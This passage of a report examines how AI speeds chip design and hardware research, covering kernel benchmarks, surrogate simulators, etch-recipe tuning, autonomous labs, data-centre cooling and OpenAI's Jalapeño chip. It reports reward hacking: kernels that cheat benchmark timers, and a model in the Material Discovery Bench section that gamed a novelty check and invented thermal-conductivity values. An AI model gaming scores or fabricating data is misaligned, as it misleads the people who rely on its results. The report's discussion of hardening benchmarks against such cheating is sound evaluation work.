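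Lin and colleagues at Nvidia test each kernel several times on random inputs and move the data to new memory addresses before every timed run, so that a kernel can't detect old inputs. They also check that nobody has replaced the timing functions. A language model checks the source code for cheating, and people review any kernel that might become the new standard for a task.

The benchmark also uses a physical limit to expose false results. A kernel can't finish faster than the processor can do the arithmetic or move the data, so its running time must be at least

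$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

Nvidia's B200 can move 8 terabytes a second to and from memory. A kernel that has to move 8 gigabytes therefore needs at least a millisecond, and a measured time of 0.1 milliseconds means something is wrong with the kernel, the timer or the calculation of the minimum time. Lin and colleagues calculate that minimum from the size of the data, not its contents, so a correct kernel could also beat it by exploiting repeated values.

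These defences have drawbacks. The benchmark bans extra streams altogether, which rules out some legitimate ways to speed up a kernel. Its memory rules can put kernels written without PyTorch, the usual AI programming library, at a disadvantage on tasks that fill more than half of the GPU's memory.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids many loopholes by running each kernel inside a complete AI framework. If a kernel returns an old or unfinished result, the AI model's answers become inaccurate, and the timer covers all the work, whichever stream it runs on. Each trial takes more computing than a test of the kernel alone because it also runs the surrounding model. Under the rules of *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, a kernel earns credit for speed only if the evaluator can confirm its output and show that the new kernel, not an existing library, did the work.

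AI agents can also help find the flaws. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) pairs an agent that attacks a benchmark with one that repairs it. The paper collects 15 known tricks from public sources, including a post-mortem of the Sakana case. A benchmark that resists all 15 may still have a flaw that nobody has found, and a stronger model is more likely to find it.

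### Learned substitutes for slow simulators

A surrogate is a model that learns to predict a slow tool's results. A design team runs the slow tool on a sample of designs, trains the surrogate on the results, and then uses the surrogate for most of the search.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses surrogates to design radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals. The shape of the metal on these chips determines how much of a signal passes from one connection to another at each frequency. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains that engineers usually start with a familiar shape and adjust it through slow parameter sweeps. Sengupta's group instead works backward from the behaviour it wants. In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta divide a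 surface into small elements that together can form almost any shape. If each element of a 16-by-16 grid either has metal or doesn't, there are about $10^{77}$ possible patterns.

An electromagnetic simulator is too slow for a large search of this kind, so a neural network predicts each pattern's behaviour instead. Karahan, Liu and colleagues described their general method in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. Wireless Design Online (2025) reported that weeks of skilled work now took hours, while MathWorks, which makes software that engineers use for such work, put the time in minutes. A newer version uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a layout. According to TechNews' *普林斯頓大學用 AI 設計射頻晶片，數月流程壓縮至 6 分鐘* (2026), it produces a layout ready for manufacture in about six minutes, a task that often took engineers months of repeated simulation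 and adjustment.

The group has also had chips made in a 90-nanometre process. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) summarises an article by Sengupta, who reports that prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. This is stronger evidence than a surrogate's own score because it comes from measuring physical chips. The summary doesn't give the size of the advantage or say how many designs failed.

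Radio circuits are unusually well suited to surrogate models. The equations of electromagnetism have been known since the 19th century, so a simulator can be very accurate if it is given the right shapes and materials. The surrogate only has to reproduce what the simulator would calculate. It can also model just a small structure, whereas the timing of a processor depends on millions of cells and on what several later tools do with them.

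For digital layouts, Chen and Han trained their network on 5,000 layouts that had gone through global routing. Collecting the data took about 63 hours with 16 processes running at once, while the full design flow would have taken about 48 days. The trained network makes a prediction in under a tenth of a second, at least 7,000 times faster than completing global routing. Across five circuits it hadn't trained on, using the network during and after placement reduced the worst timing violation by an average of 22% and total violations by an average of 51%, compared with OpenROAD's method. Chen and Han measured these gains after detailed routing rather than relying on the network's predictions.

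The network was less reliable on unfamiliar layouts. Its predictions had an average correlation with true timing of 0.77 on layouts from the placement program that supplied its training data, and 0.61 on layouts from another program. In a separate test, Chen and Han trained it on nine circuits and tested it on a tenth. It ranked 54% to 64% of layout pairs correctly, not far above the 50% expected by chance. A surrogate therefore saves the most time when a team works on many similar designs, and needs new training data when the designs change.

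### Exact checks, faster test hardware and staged tests

Formal proof is the best protection against designs that save area or time by breaking the circuit. Suppose a rewritten circuit gives a wrong answer for one input in four billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of finding the error. If leaving out that case also makes the circuit smaller, an optimiser that relies on tests will select the broken version. Requiring a proof that the old and new circuits always behave alike would rule it out.

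A proof that two circuits are equivalent may never finish. It also needs a trusted version for comparison, so it suits improvements to an existing circuit better than new designs. If the agent deliberately changes the behaviour, for example by using less precise numbers, the circuits are no longer equivalent, and engineers have to decide separately whether the change is acceptable. The proof also doesn't measure speed or power.

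Emulation on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) makes long functional tests much faster. A test that starts an operating system might need a billion clock cycles. A software simulator running 1,000 cycles a second would take more than 11 days, while an FPGA running 10 million cycles a second would take 100 seconds. Engineers can also run real AI programs on the design and find faults that appear only after long use. However, preparing a large design for FPGAs can take hours, and engineers may have to divide it among several of them. They also can't determine the final chip's speed or power use from these tests.

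A team can combine these methods by scoring every design with a proxy and running exact tests only on those that score best. In the earlier example of 10,000 trials with a proxy correlation of 0.3, choosing the top design by proxy gains about 1.2 standard deviations. If the team instead tests the ten designs with the best proxy scores and keeps the best of them, the expected gain is about 2.5. Ten exact tests on random designs would gain only 1.5, so even a weak proxy is useful for deciding what to test.

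However, the first stage discards many excellent designs. With a correlation of 0.3, the best of the 10,000 designs would typically rank around 1,200th by the proxy and have only about a 2% chance of reaching the final ten. Staging also fails if flawed designs fill the final round. The exact test would reject them all, and the team would have to repair the proxy and search again.

Another way to cope with slow trials is to learn more from each one. *Beacon* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI accelerators built from several small chips, called chiplets. One simulation can take tens of minutes, so a search can run only tens of trials. Ordinary optimisers use little more than a final score, but the simulator also reports where the chip waited for data and which parts were idle. In the paper's opening example, which had 324 possible designs, a language model given these reports found the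 best design in five trials, while a standard optimiser using only the scores needed 86.

The optimiser had tried a large arithmetic unit with too little memory, got a bad score, and avoided large arithmetic units long afterwards. The language model identified that the unit needed more memory. This example was chosen to illustrate the method. In larger tests with equal numbers of trials, Beacon's final designs scored 25–94% better than those of random search, the standard optimiser and reinforcement learning, on a measure that combined delay, energy and cost. The method works because language models have already learned a lot about hardware from human writing, which can partly replace experience.

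### More computing or new measurements

Researchers who think computing power is the scarce input can point out that most of these improvements come from having more of it. A team with more processors can stop the design flow later, which gives more accurate scores, and can run trials side by side. *NL2GDS* (Eland, Thiyagalingam and colleagues, 2026) reports running the full layout flow 100 times on a small multiplier. One run took 132 seconds, but running many at once brought the average down to 37.5 seconds per run. This increased the number of trials per hour, which helps only when the trials don't depend on one another.

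Computation can also expand a small set of results into a larger training set. *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET* used 300 detailed simulations of an experimental type of transistor to train a model, which then predicted the performance of 30,000 more designs. These designs and predictions became training data for a second model, which works backward from the desired performance to a design. The larger data set makes the second model easier to train, but adds no new information about how the transistor behaves. If the first model is wrong about some group of designs, the second will learn the same mistake.

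Simple arithmetic shows what measurements can add. If a surrogate has a correlation of $a$ with a simulator, the simulator has a correlation of $b$ with real chips, and their errors are unrelated, then the surrogate's correlation with real chips is

$$c = ab$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.8$, $c$ is 0.76, and 10,000 trials gain about 2.9 standard deviations. A perfect surrogate would raise this only to 3.1. If measurements improved the simulator until $b$ was also 0.95, the gain would be 3.5. A million trials with the original surrogate and simulator would gain 3.7. So when a simulator is already fairly good, a large increase in computing can achieve as much as improving the simulator's physics, provided that the search doesn't exploit the simulator's errors, which is hardest to avoid when the search is very large.

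Some errors in a simulator don't need measurements to correct them. A simulator that makes all designs look 5% too fast still ranks them correctly. But if it underestimates the resistance of long wires, it overrates designs that use them. Correcting this bias requires measuring the wires that a particular factory makes, or calculating their resistance from more basic physics. The calculation may be possible for an ideal wire, but calculating which defects and variations a new production line will have is much harder.

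Whether more computing or new measurements would improve the feedback more depends on the design task. For digital circuits on an established process, manufacturers have already measured the transistors and wires and put the results into the models that design tools use. More computing can improve the feedback a great deal before those models become the main limit. For a new kind of transistor or manufacturing process, the measurements may not exist yet, and the simulator can't supply them. A few hundred well-chosen measurements might improve the feedback more than millions of extra simulations, because every later simulation would use them.

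GPU kernels don't fit either answer. Developers already had real GPUs and could take as many measurements as they wanted, but the test programs evaluated the results incorrectly. People and AI agents improved the feedback by working out how the tests could fail and rewriting them, which is a form of research effort.

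## Experience from real equipment: chip factories, laboratories and data centres

When a manufacturing process or material is too new for existing measurements to support a simulator, someone has to take new measurements. Each one uses up a wafer, a sample or hours of machine time, so an AI system that learns from these measurements gets far fewer trials than AlphaChip or a kernel-writing model and has to choose them well.

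### Tuning an etch recipe

A factory makes a chip by adding and removing thin layers of material in hundreds of steps, nearly half of which use plasma, an electrically charged gas. For each plasma step, engineers need a recipe, a set of pressures, powers, gas flows and temperatures that produces the right shape on the wafer. There can be trillions of combinations, but engineers typically try only about a hundred because each test on a real wafer costs more than $1,000.

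Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes plasma equipment, turned this search into a competition in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023). Six process engineers and three algorithms each tried to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide while spending the least on trials. They could adjust 11 settings, and each trial returned six measurements, such as the hole's width at the top. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, prices based on real costs. The trials ran on a simulator calibrated with existing data, because real wafers would have been expensive and too variable for a fair contest.

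Three of the six engineers had more than seven years of experience, and the other three had less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior engineers to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. All six improved quickly at first, then slowed down as they tried to meet every requirement at once.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a method suited to expensive trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives every untried recipe $x$ a predicted distance from the target, $\mu(x)$, and an uncertainty, $\sigma(x)$. The most successful of the three algorithms then tried the recipe with the lowest value of

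$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the algorithm favours exploration. Suppose $\kappa = 1$. A recipe with a predicted distance of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 0.2, which beats a recipe with a predicted distance of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The less certain recipe might turn out much better than predicted, and testing it teaches the model more.

Without human help, the algorithms beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. Each attempt began with 32 random recipes, but a random recipe had just a 0.003% chance of meeting the target, so the first results gave little indication of which recipes to try next. Even in a single batch, testing those 32 recipes would cost $33,000. The algorithm could then test only 36 more, one at a time, before the total cost matched the engineer's. Kanarik and colleagues let one attempt continue past that point,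 and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

The algorithms did much better when the best engineer ran the early trials and narrowed the range of each setting. The narrower ranges alone raised a random recipe's chance of success to 0.27%, which would cut the average number of random tries needed from about 33,000 to 370. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median total cost fell to $52,000. Slides from Lam Research give the success rate as 99%.

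The timing of the handover from engineer to algorithm mattered a great deal. At the earliest handover tested, the algorithms had too little data, and no algorithm beat the engineer working alone in more than 43% of its attempts. A late handover meant paying for more of the engineer's slow fine-tuning. The algorithms were better at fine-tuning, perhaps because they changed many settings at once, while the engineers changed only one or two in 95% of their recipes.

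The halved cost partly reflects hindsight, because Kanarik and colleagues had to test five handover points to find the best one. Lam's slides also claim a saving in time, but the game measured only money. At four recipes per batch, the engineer's $105,000 would pay for 21 batches. If the engineer handed over after five batches, at a cost of $25,000, the algorithm could spend the other $27,000 testing 13 recipes, one per batch. That makes 18 batches in total, so the work would finish only a little sooner. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, an abstract for a later talk on the study, describes the simulator as "not precisely predictive", so the savings on real wafers could also differ.

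Still, a similar pattern has appeared in chemistry. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a review of automated laboratories, describes a comparison between 50 people and 50 runs of a Bayesian optimiser. The people got 15% higher yields over the first five experiments, but the optimiser overtook them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best possible conditions, which none of the people did.

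### Factory work since 2023

Lam announced in *AI for IC process technology development* (2023) that it was building the study's lessons into its development work. Newer methods aim to reduce the engineer's role. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) reports a method that found recipes in fewer iterations than either Lam's approach or engineers working alone. Under the same conditions, Bayesian optimisation without human help found no correct recipe.

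Language models have also started to edit recipes. In lithography, which uses light to print a circuit's pattern on the wafer, optical effects distort the printed shapes, so engineers write a recipe that adjusts the pattern in advance. In *VPEvolve* (2026), a language model changes such a recipe, runs a commercial tool to see the effect, and records when each kind of change works, including counterexamples. With only ten tool runs per case, its maximum error in the position of the printed edges was lower than that of seven other methods on both chip layers tested. These trials were also simulated, using a benchmark derived from an academic 45-nanometre design kit.

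Chip factories already collect large amounts of production data. According to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, a batch of 25 wafers went through 200 to 500 steps on older processes. At 16 nanometres and below, a batch may go through 1,000 to 2,000 steps and generate 300 to 800 gigabytes of data. The paper proposes combining machine learning with a language model to help engineers trace faults through these records.

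Data from a chip production line can show which machine drifted before a batch failed, but it is less useful for finding a new recipe. The line repeats the same settings as exactly as it can, so its records contain little about untried settings. Testing those settings uses wafers and machine time that could have produced chips for sale.

### The A-Lab and its critics

Automated laboratories are meant to make physical trials cheaper by running them without people. In a typical automated materials laboratory, software proposes a compound and a recipe, robots weigh and mix powders, and a furnace heats the mixture until it reacts. An X-ray diffractometer then measures the product. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at angles that depend on their structure, so the resulting pattern of peaks helps identify what was made. A model interprets the pattern, and the software uses the result to choose the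 next recipe.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory made this approach famous. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It tested about 350 recipes, or roughly 21 a day, and a little over a third produced their target. Recipes that a model based on published papers produced 35 of the 41 compounds. The other six required new recipes, which the system chose by combining earlier results with calculations of the energy released in each reaction.

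*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. It found that the automatic analysis of the data was unreliable. The predictions also assumed that each element had its own positions in the crystal, whereas in many real compounds different elements share positions at random. Many of the supposedly new compounds were therefore probably known disordered materials.

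Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The *Nature* paper's original title contained the phrase "novel materials". *LabApprentice* (2026), a paper on laboratory robots, cites both the *Nature* paper and a later author correction under a title with "inorganic materials" instead.

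For a system that learns from its trials, misread patterns are a bigger problem than the question of novelty. The laboratory makes a real measurement, but a model has to interpret it before it can serve as a reward. Suppose half of all trials succeed, and the model recognises both success and failure correctly 80% of the time. Using the formula for information from the discussion of Silver and Sutton's argument, each trial then provides

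$$1 - H(0.8) \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

A laboratory with perfect readings would get one bit per trial, so this one needs about 3.6 times as many trials to get the same information. Extra trials don't correct systematic mistakes, such as when the model always classifies a disordered compound as ordered.

### Periodic Labs

Periodic Labs is the clearest attempt to train a large language model on real experiments. Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led a Google DeepMind project that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, founded it in 2025. Fedus argues, much as Silver and Sutton do, that the best models have already been trained on the internet's text and need new data to improve. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) gives the example of whether an alloy will crack when hot, which only an experiment can show.

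According to *Periodic Labs* (Maini, 2026), the company started with powder synthesis because robots can already mix powders and load furnaces cheaply. Its model reads papers, runs simulations to narrow the candidates, and is trained on the measured results. The founders also want to record failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish. Papers mostly report successes, so a model trained only on them learns little about the conditions under which a recipe fails.

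In September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Neon, which has about a trillion parameters and interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, a step the A-Lab had handled poorly. *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (网易, 2026) reports that the company tested Neon on 134 difficult patterns, many from impure samples with overlapping peaks. Neon solved 55.3% of them at a little over $4 each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved about 40%, and GPT-6 Astra also scored below Neon. Both cost about $7 per problem. Neon also led on 198 easier problems about chemical systems that Periodic had excluded from its training data.

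Neon, a model trained partly on a laboratory's results, became better at interpreting new results, including for unfamiliar chemicals. Of the projects discussed here, this comes closest to showing that physical trials improve an AI system's weights as well as the product it is working on. But Neon's training also included scientific papers, code and reinforcement learning, so only a copy trained without the laboratory data could show how much the experiments contributed. All the models used Periodic's own software tools. In another comparison, at about the same cost per problem, those tools gave a success rate 3.8 times that of Claude Code with standard diffraction software.

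Periodic's laboratory runs around the clock, and the amount of text and data used for one stage of its training doubles every month. The model can keep learning from earlier results while the furnaces run new experiments, which makes better use of computing power but does not bring the next measurement any sooner. Automated laboratories also still need people. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on laboratories where robots work day and night and graduate students deal with their breakdowns remotely.

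Periodic's work is still only weakly connected to AI hardware. Its first targets include semiconductor materials, and Harvey reports on the technology site eWeek that the company is helping chip manufacturers with heat dissipation. As of June 2026, however, Maini attributed investors' interest to early sales "rather than a demonstrated scientific breakthrough". The founders acknowledge they don't know how well learning about superconductors will transfer to magnets, let alone to more distant fields.

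Other groups are building similar laboratories. Maini names Lila Sciences, which covers biology as well as materials, and Radical AI, whose first major application is alloys for hypersonic flight. In October 2026, the US national laboratory SLAC announced that it would lead a government project on autonomous discovery in catalysis and take part in eight others, including one in microelectronics (SLAC, 2026).

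### Materials for stacked chips

Much of the energy in an AI chip goes into moving data between memory and logic. Stacking the two would shorten the distance, and Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* estimates that this could cut the energy per bit by a factor of 10 to 100. But the insulating layers in the stack conduct heat poorly, so the chip overheats. The benchmark tests language models on finding insulators that conduct heat well.

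Seven models proposed more than 500 previously unknown materials that looked promising in calculations, and each model also wrote recipes for making its materials as thin films. A language model graded the recipes using criteria written by experts in the field. It found critical flaws in 81% of the recipes from GPT-5.6 Sol and 96% of those from Claude Opus 5, and judged that a reviewer would attempt only one recipe from all seven models with any expectation of success. Discovered Materials is trying to make that material. A single laboratory run takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars, so the laboratory can't try all 500. None of the seven models was from the newer GPT-6 family, which might do better.

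Some models also gamed the score. Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing it as larger and larger repeating units, and the novelty check did not detect that they were the same crystal. In another run, it made up the thermal conductivity in 15 submissions in a row. Physical trials have an advantage here because measuring a real sample would expose the invented values, but only if someone can make the material.

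### Cooling data centres

Data centres offer faster physical feedback because the equipment is already running and full of sensors. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and pumps, fans and chillers use additional electricity to remove it. Operators measure the total overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.1, every 100 watts of computing needs another 10 watts for cooling and electrical losses.

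In 2016, Evans and Gao of DeepMind reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google site by 40%. The networks had learned from years of sensor records to predict how each setting would affect efficiency, temperature and pressure. At first they only recommended settings to the operators. By 2018 the system was controlling the equipment directly, as Gamble and Gao described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different actions and chose the most efficient one that met the safety limits. Over nine months, its improvement over the historical baseline rose from 12% to about 30%. It learned, for example, to use cold winter weather to produce colder water than usual.

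The system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, but these aren't independent trials, because the weather and computing load change little between decisions. It also needs data from different seasons. Part of the rise to 30% could reflect easier conditions, since a comparison with past performance accounts for them less reliably than switching the system on and off at random.

Mistakes could shut down thousands of computers, so Google limited what the system could try. The system discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence, and the site's own control system checked every instruction against a separate set of limits. Operators could return to the ordinary controls at any time. These rules reduce what the system can learn, because the actions with the most uncertain effects are the most informative.

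Lazic and colleagues (2018) showed that some tasks need little exploration. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a system that began with little prior knowledge learned to regulate the airflow and temperature of a Google server floor after a few hours of cautious experiments. Meta instead trained its controller in a simulator before using it on a real site. In 2024 it reported that the controller had reduced supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%.

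Better cooling can free electricity to run more chips, though it doesn't improve the chips themselves. Suppose a site with a fixed power supply has a PUE of 1.1, meaning 10 watts of overhead per 100 watts of computing, and cooling uses 7 of those 10 watts. Cutting cooling power by 30% lowers the PUE to 1.079, which lets the site run about 2% more computers. At an older site with a PUE of 1.5 and 35 watts of cooling per 100 watts of computing, the same percentage cut would allow about 7.5% more. The gains can't keep compounding because an efficient site soon runs out of overhead to save.

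### Comparing the costs of trials

| Setting | Turnaround | Cost per trial | Main source of noise | Effect on AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etch recipes (Kanarik and colleagues) | Under 10 minutes in the simulator, longer on wafers | $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch | Differences between wafers, machines and measurements | Helps bring new manufacturing processes into use |
| Powder synthesis (A-Lab) | About 21 recipes a day | Not reported | Misread X-ray patterns | None unless a compound proves useful in chips |
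| Thin films (Discovered Materials) | Hours | Often hundreds of dollars | Recipes that form the wrong material | Could make stacked chips practical |
| Data centre cooling (Google) | Five minutes per decision | Wasted energy and a risk of overheating | Weather and computing load | Frees power for more chips at once |

The fastest trials in the table have the smallest potential effect. A new insulator could improve AI chips far more than better cooling could. But even after making a successful film, engineers would have to show that the material survives the other manufacturing steps, bonds to the layers around it and lasts for years in use. Many of those tests would have to run one after another, so adding furnaces wouldn't save much time.

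### Whether prior knowledge can replace trials

Kanarik and colleagues' algorithms began with no knowledge of plasma, so an engineer had to use training and experience to narrow the search first. A language model trained on the plasma physics literature might supply some of that knowledge, which would let the algorithm start earlier and waste fewer wafers. Kanarik and colleagues suggested that a good statistical prior could compete with their method of starting with a human.

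The strongest evidence that language models can reduce the number of trials needed comes from simulation. In one case, a language model needed far fewer trials than a standard optimiser to find the best chiplet design. *VPEvolve* outperformed the seven methods it was compared with, using ten trials per case, although its advantage could come from its notes and process manuals as well as from the language model's earlier training.

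In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had language models run 18 automated experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and revised a written account of how the process worked. They found that good crystals grew only between 650 and 690 °C. Eighteen experiments is a small number, but measuring how many the models saved would require running the same search with an ordinary optimiser. The written account may be more useful than the saving, since another agent could use it when growing a different film.

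The A-Lab and Discovered Materials results suggest that prior knowledge helps most when the task resembles published work. Recipes based on the literature produced most of the A-Lab's compounds, which is easier to explain if critics are right that these materials were already known. When language models had to invent recipes for materials that nobody had made, almost all the recipes failed on paper. That is a discouraging sign for new AI hardware, where the most valuable materials and processes are often the least familiar.

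Lam's game could measure this directly if a language model took the engineer's place, running the early trials and narrowing the ranges before handing over to the same algorithm. If the total cost stayed near $52,000, the model's knowledge would be worth about as much as the best engineer's. The test should also include an etch process developed after the model's training data ended, to distinguish understanding of plasma from memory of published recipes. Repeating the winning runs on real wafers, at a few tens of thousands of dollars per run, would then show whether the savings hold outside the simulator.

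## How long one turn of the loop takes and how much it returns

A better chip can speed up AI research only after a factory has made it in large numbers and data centres are using it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare the chip technology loop, in which AI systems improve chip designs and manufacturing methods, with two others. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and data used to train their successors. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more factories to produce more chips.

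| Loop | Main delay | Possible growth in effective compute | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | A trillion-fold | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make the chips | A million-fold | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 100,000-fold, or more with solar power from space | 80% |

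These numbers are very rough. The probabilities apply only once AI systems do all the work in a loop, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. For chip technology, AI would have to replace every researcher at companies like Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. The million-fold growth would also need new kinds of hardware, since Davidson and colleagues expect only about a 100-fold improvement from the current kind.

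Delays vary within the chip technology loop. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's sales that it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. Improvements to lithography machines take longer, because someone has to build and install the new machines before they can make chips. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate this loop later than software, partly because hardware experiments are physical, which makes automatic feedback harder to get.

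### Jalapeño's timetable

OpenAI's first chip is a real but unfinished example of one turn of the chip technology loop. The dates below come mainly from Shan and colleagues and from ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which reports OpenAI's talk at a chip conference.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
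| About February 2025 | First RTL code |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the laboratory |
| August 2026 | First published measurements |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned production |

OpenAI's nine months "from initial design" to tape-out are counted from the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome. Going from the architecture concept to the first working chips took somewhat under 20 months. Shan and colleagues state that OpenAI had worked with the physical chip for only three months by late August, which implies that this work began in May. ServeTheHome's summary reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was running on the chip in early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a May start.

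OpenAI's partner Broadcom shipped Jalapeño in its fiscal third quarter of 2026, according to StatementDog's earnings call transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. But Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had only engineering samples. They expected production to increase gradually during 2027, which would mean most of the chips are made about three years after the concept.

The next generation should follow sooner. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布首颗自研推理芯片Jalapeño，九个月流片创行业最快记录* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives 2028 for the second generation and a new one every year after that. A company can release a chip every year by working on several generations at once, but this doesn't shorten the time each one takes. If a chip takes three years from concept to volume production, a concept that draws on lessons from a chip in widespread use won't reach volume production until three years later. Laboratory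 tests can help sooner. By August 2026, about three months after the first Jalapeño chips came back, a revised version called B0 was in the factory. Shan and colleagues think tests on the first chips probably helped OpenAI improve B0's tracing, which records what the chip is doing.

### What AI contributed to the schedule

Futurum describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for an advanced AI chip. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took about a year. That fits *This is how AI should be used*, which summarizes Roach (2026) as saying that OpenAI halved the usual development time.

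AI was only part of the reason. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom. Broadcom also handled the chip's physical implementation and networking technology, and another partner, Celestica, worked on the boards and racks. TechSpot put OpenAI's own team at 40 people, which understates the labour involved because Broadcom's engineers also worked on the chip.

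In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited the schedule to close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and AI models that sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but also mention heavy spending, practical design choices and a very strong team. 虎嗅网 adds that OpenAI and Broadcom worked in parallel instead of handing the design from one to the other. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the same team would have taken without AI.

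AI made it easier to change the design late. OpenAI's team repeatedly simulated its workloads, changed the RTL and checked the effect on the layout. ServeTheHome reports that major changes continued until the day the team froze the RTL. Some of the benefit of faster trials may therefore have been a better chip rather than an earlier one.

How soon a chip is deployed can depend heavily on the work after tape-out. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's Rubin chip taped out in October 2025, one month before OpenAI's Jalapeño, and Rubin systems were starting to reach customers in August 2026. OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño about four months after that. Nvidia had an established supply chain and had made many earlier chips, while OpenAI was doing everything for the first time.

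### If design took no time

Suppose a cycle from concept to first silicon takes 20 months, including nine months of RTL work. If AI made the RTL work instant, the cycle would still take 11 months. A company could then complete almost 11 cycles in ten years instead of six, which is less than double the pace. If AI halved the RTL time, the cycle would take 15.5 months.

AI could shorten other stages too, but manufacturing is harder to speed up. TechCentral's *OpenAI readies its own silicon to challenge Nvidia* (2025) says a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to produce a finished chip, unless the company pays much more for faster service. At the usual speed, a company could get a new chip every six months if all the work before tape-out were instant, but it would have no time to test one chip before sending the next design to the factory.

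The saving looks smaller when the cycle ends with volume production. Cutting nine months from Jalapeño's three years would leave 27 months, making the cycle only a third faster.

### From a smaller circuit to a cheaper token

The benefit of a better circuit shrinks at every step between the circuit and the user. The largest gain OpenAI reported for a Jalapeño circuit was 56% in power, performance and area, on a multiplier for 16-bit numbers, but the matrix unit as a whole became only 10% smaller.

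If the matrix unit takes up 30% of the chip, as in the earlier example, one way OpenAI can use the freed 3% is to make the chip 3% smaller. If the chip makes up a fifth of the hardware's cost, with the rest going to memory, networking, host computers and other parts, the hardware becomes about 0.6% cheaper. If hardware makes up three quarters of the cost of each token, the cost per token falls by about 0.45%.

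The other option is to fit 11% more matrix circuits into the same space. This helps only when arithmetic limits the chip's speed. If that is true for 40% of the running time, the total time falls by 4%. If hardware is still three quarters of the cost and the energy used per token stays the same, each token becomes about 3% cheaper. In this example, the extra circuits are worth more than the smaller chip, and OpenAI chose them. Jalapeño's main die is already about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so the team could not simply have made it bigger.

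The shares in this example are invented, but a gain in one unit usually shrinks in this way, as the speedup of AlphaEvolve's kernels did.

The whole Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems (the GB200 and GB300), a much larger gain than one circuit offers. But Shan and colleagues argue that Rubin is the fairer comparison, because it uses the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño. Jalapeño beat Rubin on work per watt but was about equal on tokens per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, and Jalapeño did not. Shan and colleagues estimate that this technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, so Jalapeño may pull ahead if it adopts it. They caution that OpenAI supplied the figures, though they watched some of the tests themselves, and that the workload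 was simpler than real agents' work.

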